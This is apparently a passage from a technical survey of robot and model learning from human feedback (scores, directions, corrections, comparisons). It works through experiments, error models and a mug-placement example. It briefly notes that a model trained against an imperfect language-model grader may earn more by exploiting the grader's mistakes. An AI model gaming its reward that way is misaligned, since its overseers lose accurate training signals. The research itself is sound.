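The fading praise is a problem for TAMER too, which assumes that an action in a given state deserves the same score whenever it happens. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption with another virtual dog. Participants watched it walk to a goal three times and scored every step from −50 to 50. On the first two walks, one group saw the dog go straight through forbidden squares, another saw it take a detour that avoided them but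 wasn't the shortest route, and a third saw it take the shortest route. On the last walk, every group saw the dog take the detour.

People who had seen the dog improve gave the first step of its last walk an average feedback of 9.8, while those who had seen no change gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the dog get worse gave it −10.8. So people praised or scolded the same step in the same place depending on how the dog had behaved before.

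MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people's scores resemble the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value the learner can expect from its current policy. Suppose the robot usually leaves the mug at (0, 0), worth −25, and then puts it at (3, 3), worth −1. The advantage is 24, so the owner praises it. Once the robot usually puts the mug at (3, 4), worth 0, placing it at (3, 3) has an advantage of −1, so the owner criticizes it. A learner that treated both scores as facts about (3, 3) would average them, even though they differ only because the robot's usual behavior changed.

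Their algorithm uses each score once, to make the action it refers to more or less likely. It is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, and is unrelated to the COACH that learns from directional corrections. The update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, f is the score, α sets the size of the step and π(a | s) is the probability of the action. If the scores match the advantage, the policy settles at a local optimum. No score means no change, so a teacher who has nothing to complain about can stop.

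The dog experiment shows that scores depend on the learner's policy, but the scores match the advantage only loosely. A dog that does what it always does has an advantage of zero, yet people who saw no change gave the lowest average score. Ho and colleagues' participants kept praising steps after the dog had mastered the path, although those steps should also have earned zero. People seem to compare the learner's behaviour with its past behaviour and also judge it against some standard of their own.

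### Seven out of ten

The steps on a rating scale may also be uneven. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) point out in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* that a person may not treat the step from 3 to 5 as equal to the step from 5 to 7. If the owner of the desk subtracts one point per centimetre instead of 0.2 points per squared centimetre, the four ratings become 5, 5, 7 and 6, and the four-rating method puts the mug at (3, 4.25). That error is small, but the robot has no way to determine how uneven a scale is.

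Yu and colleagues asked 90 online workers to judge three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers answered "good" or "bad", and half gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers showed the same 100 clips twice without telling the workers.

| Answers that matched the second time | Share |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| Score, exact match | 25.2% |
| Score, within 1 point | 58.2% |
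| Score, within 2 points | 77.7% |

Counting repeated scores as consistent when they are within two points of each other is generous, but it doesn't explain why people were as consistent with scores as with "good" or "bad". Someone clicking at random would match themselves about 40 percent of the time under this rule, compared with 50 percent with two buttons. Drift is a more serious problem, since 41 of the 45 people giving scores changed their average by more than half a point between the two rounds, even though the robot did exactly the same things in both.

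The researchers then trained a separate TAMER learner on each person's answers and ran it on the real arm. Learners trained on raw scores did slightly worse than those trained on "good" or "bad". A program called STEADY sorted each person's scores into a favourable and an unfavourable group and gave more weight to those far from the other group. Learners trained with STEADY earned 4.2 points more than those trained on "good" or "bad", on a scale from −50 to 14. The extra detail in the scores helped only after a correction for how each person used the rating scale.

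A more cautious remedy is to keep only the order of the rewards, which an uneven scale doesn't change. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) does this for comparisons when the learner doesn't know how differences in reward translate into preferences. It changes the policy slightly in a random direction, collects repeated judgments of whether the old or the new behaviour is better, and moves the policy towards the one the majority prefers.

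When a learner serves several people, comparisons alone may not show which way their average reward improves. Suppose that in one household, moving the mug to the right raises one owner's reward by 3 points per centimetre and lowers the other's by 1. In a second household, it raises one owner's reward by 1 point per centimetre and lowers the other's by 3. The comparisons are identical, since one owner in each home prefers right and the other left, but the average reward rises to the right in the first home and to the left in the second. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) use an example like this in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* to prove that the problem can arise even when the comparisons are error-free.

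Scores would show which owner's preference is stronger, if a point meant the same to both. Comparisons can also reveal strength if people answer less consistently when two options are close in value, because how often they choose each option then depends on how strongly they prefer it. Chen and colleagues show that a learner can in that case recover the average gradient up to a constant multiple. This takes on the order of d²/ε⁴ comparisons for an error of ε, so halving the error takes 16 times as many.

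### Judging without knowing the answer

The pilot study by Knox and colleagues gave little support to the idea that scoring takes less skill than showing what to do. Sixteen students trained a simulated cart to balance a pole and a car to climb a hill, once by scoring and once by demonstrating. Demonstration gave better results on both tasks.

The order of the two methods mattered, however. Scoring did almost as well as demonstration when it came second, but most students had scored first. The tasks were also easy to control with two or three keys, so they are a poor test of a claim about tasks that people can't do themselves.

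The claim is also weaker than it sounds. The owner can say that (3, 3) is better than (0, 0) without knowing anything about (3, 4), but needs some idea of what a ten would look like to give (3, 3) nine out of ten.

### The better side of the lamp

Scores also let a learner compare good actions that lie far apart. Suppose the lamp is back on the desk, with its base around (0, 4), and the owner now prefers the right-hand spot. Placing the mug at (3, 4) earns a reward of 0, and placing it at (−3, 4) earns −4. Anywhere else, the reward falls from one of these two scores with the squared distance to that spot, using whichever spot gives the higher result.

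The robot starts at (−2, 0), where the reward is −21. The direction of steepest improvement there is (−2, 8), scaled to length one, which points straight at the left-hand spot, (−3, 4). A robot that follows such directions ends up at that spot, where every small move lowers the reward, so the owner has no improvement to suggest. The robot can learn that the right-hand spot is better from two ratings, −4 on the left and 0 on the right.

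But the robot gets the second rating only if it tries the right-hand side, and the first rating gives it no reason to. A learner that uses ratings to estimate slopes also climbs to (−3, 4). MacGlashan and colleagues guarantee only a local optimum, and Zhang and Ying guarantee only a point where the slope is zero. Only learners that search widely get the advantage. On a desk that extends 8 centimetres to either side of the lamp, five random starting points would all lead to the wrong spot about one time in forty. In six dimensions, it might be that only a tiny share of starting points lead to the better peak.

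The robot doesn't need numbers for this either. Telling it "The right-hand side is better" would be enough. An owner can also avoid the problem by pointing at the best spot instead of the nearest improvement. From (−2, 0), the exact direction to that spot is (5, 4), which passes to the right of the lamp.

### Results that come late

An owner who comes home to a coffee stain can give the day a score of 2 without seeing which movement caused it. To give a correction, the owner would have to specify which movement to change. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) shows that one such score at the end of each episode can be enough to learn a good policy.

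In their model, the chance of each score depends on a weighted sum of features of the whole episode. After every episode, the program estimates the weights from all the scores so far and chooses the policy with the best estimate after adding a margin for uncertainty. The total loss over N episodes grows roughly as √N, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

The bound assumes that the learner knows how its actions change the world and which features of an episode matter. It also contains a factor of e^(8B), where B limits the size of the weights. This factor is already about 3,000 when B is 1. Elahi and colleagues used a much narrower margin in their experiments, which were simulations on small grids with no human teachers.

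### Past the teacher's own skill

Elahi and colleagues also note that the quality of the demonstrations limits a policy learned from them. Learning from scores avoids this limit, at least in principle, because a person can recognise a better result than they could produce.

In the desk example, suppose the owner's unsteady hand puts the mug down 2 centimetres off, but the owner notices any loss of a point or more. A robot that copies the owner's placements one by one will also be 2 centimetres off. A robot that learns from the owner's scores can get within 1 centimetre, where the loss is 1 point. The owner can't notice smaller errors, so the scores give the robot no further guidance, and its accuracy is limited by what the owner can notice rather than by how steady the owner's hand is.

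None of these experiments with human teachers showed a learner outperforming the person who scored it. Zhang and Ying quantify the limit on how far a judge's feedback can improve a learner. When two policies are closer in value than a threshold, a judge may not be able to tell which is better. If the judge sees a batch of examples from each policy, the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Halving the threshold therefore takes four times as many examples, provided the judge can still take them all in.

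## How noise and bias affect each kind of feedback

Averaging more answers reduces noise but not bias. If the owner of the desk always names a spot 1 centimetre too far to the right, the average of a million labels is still (4, 4).

Noise in directions also averages out. If the owner points 45 degrees too far left half the time and 45 degrees too far right the other half, the average arrow is shorter but points straight at the best spot. With distances, the learner should average the reports before the calculation squares them. Reports of 4 and 6 centimetres average to the true 5, but their squares average to 26 instead of 25.

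Repeated errors do lasting harm if they persist when the learner reaches the best action, because they then push the learner away from it again. If the errors shrink to zero at that point, they only slow learning.

| Feedback | Repeated error | Where the mug ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Tilted by 60°, with steps of half the remaining distance | (3, 4), but slowly |
| Direction | Tilted by 60°, with steps of 1 cm | About 1 cm from (3, 4), circling it |
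| Distance | 1 cm too short | (3, 4), after one extra report |
| Absolute correction | Only 80% of the change needed | (3, 4), if the robot keeps asking |
| Absolute correction | 1 cm too far right | (4, 4) |
| Scalar reward | 2 points too high everywhere | (3, 4) |
| Scalar reward | 2 extra points per centimetre to the right | (4, 4) |

### Following a tilted arrow

Suppose the owner always points at an angle φ to one side of the best spot. The robot is a distance D away and moves by a fraction f of that distance. By the law of cosines, its new distance D′ satisfies

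D′² = D²(1 + f² − 2f cos φ).

A step brings the mug closer whenever f is less than 2 cos φ, so a short enough step helps for any tilt under 90 degrees. With a tilt of 60 degrees and f = 1/2, the bracket equals 0.75, so each step leaves √0.75, or about 0.866, of the distance. A mug that starts 5 centimetres away is still 1.2 centimetres away after ten steps. Without the tilt, ten steps would bring it within a tenth of a millimetre.

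A robot that hears only directions doesn't know what half the remaining distance is. If it takes steps of a fixed length e, then

D′² = D² + e² − 2De cos φ,

and it gets closer only while D is greater than e/(2 cos φ). With steps of 1 centimetre and a tilt of 60 degrees, that limit is 1 centimetre. At that distance, the mug's current position, its next position and the best spot form an equilateral triangle, so the mug goes round the corners of a hexagon with the best spot in the middle. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues describe the size of COACH's basic correction as arbitrary, but a fixed step limits how close the learner can get. COACH partly avoids this by taking smaller steps when the teacher's signs stop agreeing. That happens here too, because the direction to the best spot keeps turning as the mug circles it.

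A learner that calculates the best spot from two bearings is more sensitive to this kind of error. If the owner points 10 degrees too far clockwise from both (0, 0) and (6, 0), the lines cross at about (4.07, 3.81), which is 1.1 centimetres from the best spot. Asking again from the same two places gives the same answer. A third bearing from elsewhere would usually reveal the error, because the three lines would no longer meet at one point.

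Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, give a general rule for learners that follow a gradient. They assume that the bias b in the learner's estimate of the gradient ∇f satisfies

‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ².

The first term shrinks with the gradient, which is zero at the optimum, while the second stays the same size everywhere. If ζ is zero and m is less than 1, the gradient can still shrink to zero, but the bound on the number of steps grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m), or 1/(1 − m)² if noise dominates. A gradient tilted by 60 degrees and shortened by half has m = 0.75, so the bound is four times as large without noise and up to 16 times as large with it. If ζ isn't zero, the squared gradient can stop shrinking at about ζ²/(1 − m), no matter how many steps the learner takes.

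On the original desk, the slope of the reward is 2 points per centimetre for every centimetre of error. A constant pull of 2 points per centimetre to the right therefore balances the true slope at (4, 4), where the error is 1 centimetre. The two balance only because the slope gets steeper with distance. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example in which the slope stays at 1 at every distance, so a constant bias of 2 in the wrong direction always outweighs it and the learner moves away for ever. They leave open whether a modified method could prevent this.

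The 90-degree limit also appears in neuroscience. Neural networks usually learn by sending errors backwards through copies of their forward connections, which is hard to imagine in a brain. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* describes a network that sends the errors back through random connections instead. The network can still learn if its teaching signal is, on average, within 90 degrees of the usual one.

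### A label that is always a centimetre off

An owner who under-corrects might name a spot only 80 percent of the way from the mug to the right spot, (3, 4). When the mug is at (0, 0), the owner names (2.4, 3.2), and once the mug is there, the owner names (2.88, 3.84). Each correction shrinks the error to a fifth, so the robot soon gets there if it follows the latest label. If it averages all the labels instead, the early ones slow it down, much as stale corrections did in D-COACH.

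A constant offset is harder to detect. Moving the mug revealed a constant error in the distance reports, but it doesn't reveal this offset, because the owner names (4, 4) wherever the mug is. To find it, the learner needs some cases where it already knows the right answer.

Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, collected steering corrections from 34 people in a driving simulator. The participants watched 12 recorded drives and turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done, although the car didn't respond. A planning program calculated the right wheel angle at each moment. Some people turned too far and others not far enough, and some turned too late and others too early.

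A neural network then learned a numerical summary of each person's habits and used it to adjust their labels. On a drive held out of training, this improved the labels by 63 percent. The summaries correlated strongly with the tendencies to over-correct and react late, but not significantly with driving experience, gaming experience or personality.

In a follow-up study, *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), people labeled 16 such drives and then taught a simulated car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. The car reached the ball more often when it learned from adjusted labels than when it used DAgger with the raw labels or when it copied demonstrations.

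The method assumes that people's habits carry over from the calibration drives to the new task, and that each drive has one right solution. These assumptions are reasonable for steering around a block. It's harder to calibrate a teacher whose objective is a matter of taste, such as where an owner likes a mug to go, because no planner can compute the right answer.

### Errors in scores

A constant added to every score is harmless, as it was for the four-rating method. But if the owner gives 2 extra points for every centimetre to the right, perhaps because the mug is easier to see there, the scores follow

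−(x − 3)² − (y − 4)² + 2x,

which peaks at (4, 4). In general, an extra s points per centimetre moves the peak by s/2 centimetres. On the desk where errors towards the front or back cost 25 times as much, the same bias in that direction would move the peak by only s/50. Biased scores therefore do the most damage where the owner cares least about the exact position, which limits the loss.

A constant error in the reward can be harmful in a task with many steps. If a robot gets an extra point for each step and can influence how long the task lasts, it gets a higher total reward by taking detours.

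When the teacher can only answer "good" or "bad", errors reduce the difference between the average scores of right and wrong actions. If the teacher is wrong with probability p and the learner counts the answers as 1 and −1, the average answer is 1 − 2p times the correct one, which is 60 percent of it at p = 0.2 and zero at p = 0.5. A smaller average is harder to distinguish from noise, so the number of answers needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)², which is 25 at p = 0.4 and 2,500 at p = 0.49. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports the same threshold in two test domains, where learners converged fully when the error rate was below one half, but not at one half or above.

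False positives and false negatives may not be equally common. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies language models that learn from a program's marks of 0 or 1, and it treats the two error rates separately. If the program marks a wrong answer as right with probability a, and a right answer as wrong with probability b, then wrong answers get an average mark of a and right answers get 1 − b. The average mark is the true mark multiplied by 1 − a − b, plus a, so right answers still score higher on average as long as a + b is less than 1.

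That calculation requires the error rates to be the same for every answer. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that they aren't when the marker is a language model, because its errors depend on things like the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt. A model in training may then get more reward by exploiting the marker's mistakes than by answering correctly.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested answer keys in which the model's own most common wrong answer replaced the correct one for some training questions. The model therefore earned rewards for mistakes it already tended to make. With up to 30 percent of the key corrupted, most models did nearly as well as with a clean one. Qwen models tolerated up to 70 percent on mathematics and science questions, but they got worse at 50 percent on graph problems, as did Llama models.

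On any one corrupted question, this error is a bias. Across many questions, the wrong answers may have little in common, so a model can match the key only by memorising them. This would be consistent with the study's finding that the models that fitted a clean key fastest were the least robust to a corrupted one.

### Sets wide enough to allow for error

CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), a method by Li and colleagues, builds its sets of acceptable actions from half-spaces. Each half-space contains every action closer to the corrected action than to the learner's own. For example, if the mug is at (0, 0), the owner points along (0.6, 0.8), and the program takes a 1-centimetre step in that direction, the half-space is everything beyond the line 0.6x + 0.8y = 0.5.

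This still leaves about half of the possible actions, so the program narrows the set:

1. It turns the teacher's arrow by an angle α, in many different directions if the action has more than two components.
2. It treats the ends of the turned arrows as rejected actions.
3. It keeps only the actions that are closer to the end of the teacher's arrow than to any rejected one.

The boundary between two arrows of equal length runs midway between them, so the remaining set is a cone that opens by α/2 on each side of the teacher's arrow. The cone is 2.7 centimetres wide at (3, 4) when α = 30 degrees, and 10 centimetres wide there when α = 90 degrees. The program can also move the tip of the cone slightly along the arrow to exclude the learner's own action. For absolute corrections, CLIC can use a ball around the named action instead.

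The edges of these sets are soft. If a⁻ is the rejected action and a⁺ the preferred one, a candidate a gets the weight

1 / (1 + exp(−(‖a − a⁻‖ − ‖a − a⁺‖)/T)).

For the half-space above with T = 0.5, the best spot (3, 4) gets a weight of 0.88 and the rejected spot (0, 0) gets 0.12. As T shrinks to zero, the weights become 1 and 0. For a cone, the program multiplies the weights from all its half-spaces. It then multiplies the result by the current policy's probability for the action, and trains the policy towards these new probabilities. A wrong correction therefore makes the right action less likely but doesn't rule it out for good, unlike a cut on the wrong side when the robot was learning weights.

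Li and colleagues tested both choices on the task of placing a square nut on a peg. Success fell sharply when the set's edges were almost strict and declined when they were very soft. It was also much lower when the program ignored the current policy and weighted all actions in the set equally.

Li and colleagues' proof that the overlap of the sets narrows down to optimal actions, where these form one connected region, rests on three conditions:

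- The policy always gives some probability to the actions in the overlap.
- The teacher has some chance of correcting any action that isn't optimal.
- Every set contains at least one optimal action.

A mistaken teacher can break only the third condition. That condition also seems too weak when there are several optimal actions. If every spot between (3, 4) and (5, 4) is optimal, one set might contain only the left end and the next only the right end. Each set would meet the condition, but their overlap could be empty. The proof needs all the sets to share an optimal action, which the condition guarantees only if there is one.

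### CLIC with good and bad corrections

Li and colleagues tested CLIC on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target, placing a nut on a peg, moving a can to a bin and lifting an object with two arms. The teacher was a scripted policy that gave feedback every second step if the robot's action was too far from its own. They ran each method three times, for 160 episodes per run, and calculated success rates from the last eight episodes of each run.

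| Method | Exact action | Action with random error | Action turned by 45° | Exact direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC with cones | 95% | 91% | 88% | 93% |
| CLIC with balls | 97% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| CLIC with cones, single-peak policy | 83% | 53% | 62% | 65% |
| Diffusion policy | 96% | 34% | 30% | 1.5% |
| HG-DAgger | 78% | 17% | 28% | – |
| D-COACH, batch version | – | – | – | 39% |

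These averages were calculated from the results for each task, because some of the paper's printed averages don't match those results. For example, the paper lists an average of 39.9 percent for the diffusion policy with turned actions, but its four results average 29.9 percent. The ball's average with random errors is 94 percent, not the printed 93.

Balls don't work with directional feedback because the program doesn't know how far to go. If it takes a 1-centimetre step from (0, 0) and draws a ball of radius 0.5 around the endpoint, the ball excludes (3, 4). A cone covers every distance, so it stays valid as long as it is wide enough.

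The diffusion policy collapses for a different reason. Li and colleagues argue that flexible policies overfit, copying each mistaken label as though it were a separate good action. In a small test with one state and six or seven noisy labels, another flexible policy did this, while CLIC found a single peak near the right action. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because HG-DAgger uses a single-peak policy that averages conflicting labels, and it did even worse with random errors.

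Both kinds of simulated error also shrink as the robot improves. The random errors are proportional to the distance between the robot's action and the right one. The turned actions keep the true length of the correction, so the label is 3.8 centimetres off when a mug is 5 centimetres from its place, and less than 0.8 centimetres off when it is 1 centimetre away. The results therefore don't show how CLIC would perform with an owner who always names a spot a centimetre too far right. They also don't cover a teacher who gives only directions and gets them wrong, since the turned actions include the correct distance.

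The width of the cone has to suit the teacher's accuracy. If the owner's arrow is 45 degrees off, the cone must open at least 45 degrees on each side to include the best spot, so α must be at least 90 degrees. On the nut task, success with turned actions fell once α was below 90 degrees. With exact feedback, it fell only when α was above 120 degrees, because the cone then included too many bad actions. Li and colleagues used 100 degrees for noisy feedback and 30 degrees for exact feedback, but they knew the angle of the noise because they had created it. Without that knowledge, a designer might do best to choose an α between 90 and 120 degrees, which worked in both cases on this task.

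A teacher may also correct only part of an action. In the two-armed task, Li and colleagues had the teacher correct one arm at a time, so each label included any error the other arm was making. CLIC with cones still succeeded 99 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the diffusion policy, which also copied the uncorrected arm's action.

In a less controlled test by Li and colleagues, a person used corrections to teach a real robot arm to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. From the hardest starting positions, CLIC succeeded in 80 percent of trials, while a diffusion policy trained on the same data succeeded in 30 percent. They used only ten starting positions for each level of difficulty, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

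### How rational to assume the teacher is

Another way to allow for errors is to model how often the teacher makes them. The Boltzmann model, which we used earlier for a choice between two spots, gives an option c the probability

exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′)),

where the sum covers all the available options c′. The robot needs an estimate of β to interpret the answers. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that researchers often just set it to 1.

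Suppose the owner's β is 0.1, but the robot assumes β = 1. Under the true objective, the owner has an 8 percent chance of choosing (0, 0) over (3, 4), but the robot calculates a chance of about 1 in 72 billion. After one such mistake, it will assign a higher probability to almost any objective that rates the two spots about equally than to the true one. A robot that assumes β = 0.01 gives the owner's answers too little weight. It needs about five times as many correct answers as it would with the right β to become equally confident that (3, 4) is better, but a single mistake has little effect.

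Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people on grids of coloured squares, where the objective gave each of four colours a value. The robot received five demonstrations, five comparisons between routes, or five instructions to stop along a planned route. They first estimated β from the simulated people's feedback on four known objectives. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the robot learned far better with the estimated β than with β = 1. Setting β too low did much less harm than setting it too high.

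They also offer a proof that, if a person never makes mistakes, the true objective is among the most likely ones whatever β the robot assumes, but this isn't true in general. If the owner prefers (3, 4) to (0, 0), an objective that peaks at (6, 8) makes that choice even more likely than the true objective does, because it separates them by 75 points instead of 25. The advice to guess a low β therefore rests mainly on the simulations and on the fact that a low β keeps the robot from becoming too confident.

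Ghosal and colleagues tested the same method, fitting β, on demonstrations from simulated people with three kinds of bias. It improved learning from people who undervalued later rewards and people who paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, but not from people who overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. Ghosal and colleagues measured the result as regret, where 0 is as good as knowing the true objective and 1 is no better than acting at random. For people with both of the first two biases, fitting β reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a robot that knew the exact biases.

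With optimistic and pessimistic people, the best β varied from one objective to another, so an estimate from the calibration objectives didn't work for other objectives. Some strong biases also made it impossible to tell the objectives apart, because all of them explained the person's behaviour about equally well.

Fitting β treats bias as noise, so the robot gives the teacher's feedback less weight but doesn't correct the bias. Suppose the owner always names a spot 1 centimetre too far right, and the robot measures this error on a calibration task. For absolute corrections on the desk, the fitted value is β = 1. After 100 labels at (4, 4), the robot would estimate that the best spot was there, with an uncertainty of less than a millimetre in each direction, even though that is a centimetre too far right. With Schrum and colleagues' approach, the robot would instead learn to subtract the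 centimetre.

An estimate of β can also help the robot choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In the simulations, demonstrations gave more information than comparisons when people were highly rational, but less when they made many mistakes. A person giving a demonstration chooses from many possible actions, most of which reveal little, whereas the robot can pick a comparison whose answer will be informative.

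Ghosal and colleagues also tried this with seven people, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback. The study was small, and it relied on telling people what to want, which isn't possible when the robot has to learn what they want.

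### Mistakes over many steps

In a long task, even an occasional mistake can make a teacher's recordings much less useful. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who normally follows a good policy π*, but at each step has a probability η of following a noise distribution ν instead:

π_η = (1 − η)π* + ην.

The learner tries to match the good policy but sees only the noisy one. If it has only recordings of the expert, the number of recordings it may need grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H + 2), where η is the fraction of steps with mistakes and H is the number of steps. In a 200-step task with mistakes at 10 percent of steps, that factor is about 1.7 billion. Most recordings contain an early mistake, after which they may show only situations that a good learner would never reach.

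If the learner can act for itself and ask the noisy expert what to do in the situations it meets, the corresponding factor is H²/(1 − η)², or about 49,000. The ratio of the two bounds isn't an exact saving, because they also depend differently on the required accuracy, but only the bound for recordings grows exponentially with the length of the task. The advantage of asking comes entirely from the noise, since with a perfect expert, recordings alone are as good in the worst case.

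These bounds assume that the learner knows how often the expert errs and what the errors look like. When it doesn't, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the expert has one right action in each situation and that no wrong action gets more than a share ρ of the noise. The learner can then find the right actions if

η(1 + ρ) < 1.

The expert gives the right action with a probability of at least 1 − η and any particular wrong action with a probability of at most ηρ. The condition is that 1 − η is larger than ηρ, so the right action is the expert's most common answer. If the mistakes are spread over many actions, the expert can be wrong most of the time and still be a useful teacher. If the expert always makes the same mistake, ρ is 1 and η must be below one half, the same threshold as for "good" and "bad" scores.

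Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models to add 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The noisy teacher had a 20 percent chance of an error at each token and produced only noise after its first error. Even at one token per step, only about one solution in a thousand would be free of errors. A student that copied the teacher's solutions learned nothing, even after more than a million of them.

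Standard on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher assesses each token, also failed. Sriraman and colleagues' version reached perfect accuracy. In their version, the student always writes its most likely next token instead of choosing one at random, and the training accounts for the teacher's noise. With a perfect teacher, copying was the fastest method.

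They also used a larger model to teach a smaller one to solve school mathematics problems. The teacher solved about 60 percent of the problems under normal settings, but none when the researchers made its choice of words much more random. The student still learned to solve some problems from the more random teacher under one of the two versions of their method, but it learned nothing through copying or standard distillation.

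## How many labels each kind of feedback needs in experiments

In theory, a learner that gets exact scores needs about d times as many answers as one that gets gradients, where d is the number of components in an action. Few experiments have tested this by giving both kinds of feedback to the same learner on the same task. Schiavi and colleagues came close with CueLearner, which compared directions, scores and demonstrations as ways to help a robot explore.

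### A learned model that stands in for the teacher

CueLearner collects the teacher's answers before the main training starts. The robot tries random actions, and the teacher gives a direction h for each one. A neural network φ learns to predict εh, a step of fixed size ε in that direction, from the state s and the action a. The program then uses the network instead of the teacher and applies it repeatedly to the robot's planned action:

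a_{k+1} = a_k + φ(s, a_k).

The program stops moving the planned spot when the steps become very short or when it reaches a set limit. On the desk, with ε = 1 centimetre, a perfect model would move the planned spot from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), then to (1.2, 1.6), and reach (3, 4) after five steps. With ε = 2 centimetres, the planned spot would alternate between 1 centimetre short of (3, 4) and 1 centimetre past it. A real network can't reverse direction so abruptly, so its steps should get shorter near the best spot. The program stores each direction with the action it refers to, so old answers don't become outdated as they do in D-COACH.

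For a limited period during training, the program refines the robot's actions in every second episode. The robot also learns from the task's own reward, which is usually zero. In simulated billiards, it chooses the direction of each shot and gets 1 point if a ball goes into a pocket. In the navigation task, a simulated four-legged robot chooses which way to walk. It gets 10 points for reaching a goal 5 to 15 metres away and loses 10 for a collision.

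| Feedback | Labels in billiards | Labels in navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | 500–1,000 | 350–500 |
| Scores, "right" or "wrong" | About 5 times as many | Almost 10 times as many |
| Demonstrations | About as many as directions | 50–100 |

In billiards, the directions cut training steps by about a third. In navigation, the robot learned almost nothing without help. Schiavi and colleagues suggest that demonstrations did so well there because walking straight towards the goal usually works and takes few examples to learn. A hand-written rule for walking straight towards the goal worked about as well as the demonstrations.

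The action in both tasks is a single angle, so d is 1 and directions have no advantage in theory. But the theory assumes that the reward changes smoothly with the action, and here the score was only "right" or "wrong". The teacher answered "right" if the action was within 5 degrees of the correct one in billiards, or within 20 degrees in navigation. A random billiards shot is within 5 degrees about once in 36 tries, so almost every score is "wrong" and rules out only a small part of the circle, whereas the answer "clockwise" rules out half.

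In information theory, an answer that is equally likely to be "clockwise" or "anticlockwise" carries 1 bit of information, while an answer that is "wrong" 35 times out of 36 carries about 0.18 bits. The ratio of 5.5 is close to what the experiment found in billiards, but this may be partly luck, since the same calculation for navigation gives a ratio of 2 and the experiment found almost 10. CueLearner tested directions against simple approval, and a score that reported the error in degrees would have given the learner much more information.

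All these labels came from programs (a previously trained player in billiards and a path planner in navigation). A program can tell a shot that is 4 degrees off from one that is 6 degrees off, but a person usually can't. A person's errors would probably hurt the scores more than the directions. If a person wrongly approved 3 percent of the bad shots, about half of all approvals would be mistakes. A person judging directions would mostly make mistakes on shots that were already nearly right.

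### Directions against exact corrections

Schiavi and colleagues also compared directions with absolute corrections. They took a trained billiards policy and changed the game by adding a constant error to every shot or to the observed positions of the balls, or by tilting gravity slightly. The two kinds of feedback needed about the same number of labels and led to nearly the same performance. Both worked about ten times faster than further reinforcement learning without a teacher.

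However, the researchers allowed both methods to change a shot by at most 1 degree in the first case and 0.3 degrees in the others, because learning was unstable without such limits. When changes are this small, a direction gives the learner most of the information that an exact correction would. The limits also kept both methods from recovering all of the lost performance, whereas reinforcement learning eventually recovered all of it.

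The method did less well when the robot needed large corrections. In a new building with doorways and narrow corridors, the navigation policy reached its goal 68 percent of the time. Refinement lowered this success rate to 65 percent with a limit of 60 degrees and to 61 percent with no effective limit. When the path planner replaced the learned model, also with no effective limit, the success rate rose to 93 percent.

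In a final test, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. They labelled 500 actions in less than 40 minutes by choosing "clockwise", "anticlockwise" or "already optimal". A policy trained in simulation with these labels then guided a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions. They didn't collect human scores for comparison, so the ratios of five and ten come only from simulated teachers.

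### Six kinds of feedback on ten tasks

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares more kinds of feedback, but none is a direction. Its tasks include six simulated bodies that run, hop or swim, a robot arm that sweeps an object into place, and three driving situations. A program produced 10,000 labels for each kind of feedback, mostly on clips of up to 50 steps. A reward model was trained on these labels and then used to train a new policy.

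| Feedback | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of total rewards into ten equal parts and scored the clip from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Chose the clip with the higher total reward, leaving out near ties |
| Demonstration | Ran expert policies, and treated the best run as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | Ran expert policies from the same starting state, and kept the best run if it beat the learner's |
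| Description | Gave the average reward of a group of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | Chose the better of two such groups |

A correction here is a whole new run. The reward model learns only that the new run was better than the old one, so it gets no direction or distance.

The ratings based on lost value, mentioned earlier, were an alternative that the study explored. They use the optimality gap,

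V(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_{H−1} + γ^H V(s_H)),

where V is the total future reward the expert expects from a state, H is the length of the clip and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the expert expects 10 points from the starting state, and the clip earns 2 points and ends in a state from which the expert expects 5. Without discounting, the gap is 3. This helps in tasks such as billiards, where most clips earn nothing and so have the same total reward. In the running and hopping tasks, the two kinds of rating were nearly equivalent.

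To simulate mistakes, the program added random noise to the rewards behind the labels. This reversed close comparisons more often than clear ones. For demonstrations, it altered the recorded states and actions instead. The study didn't simulate a teacher with a consistent bias.

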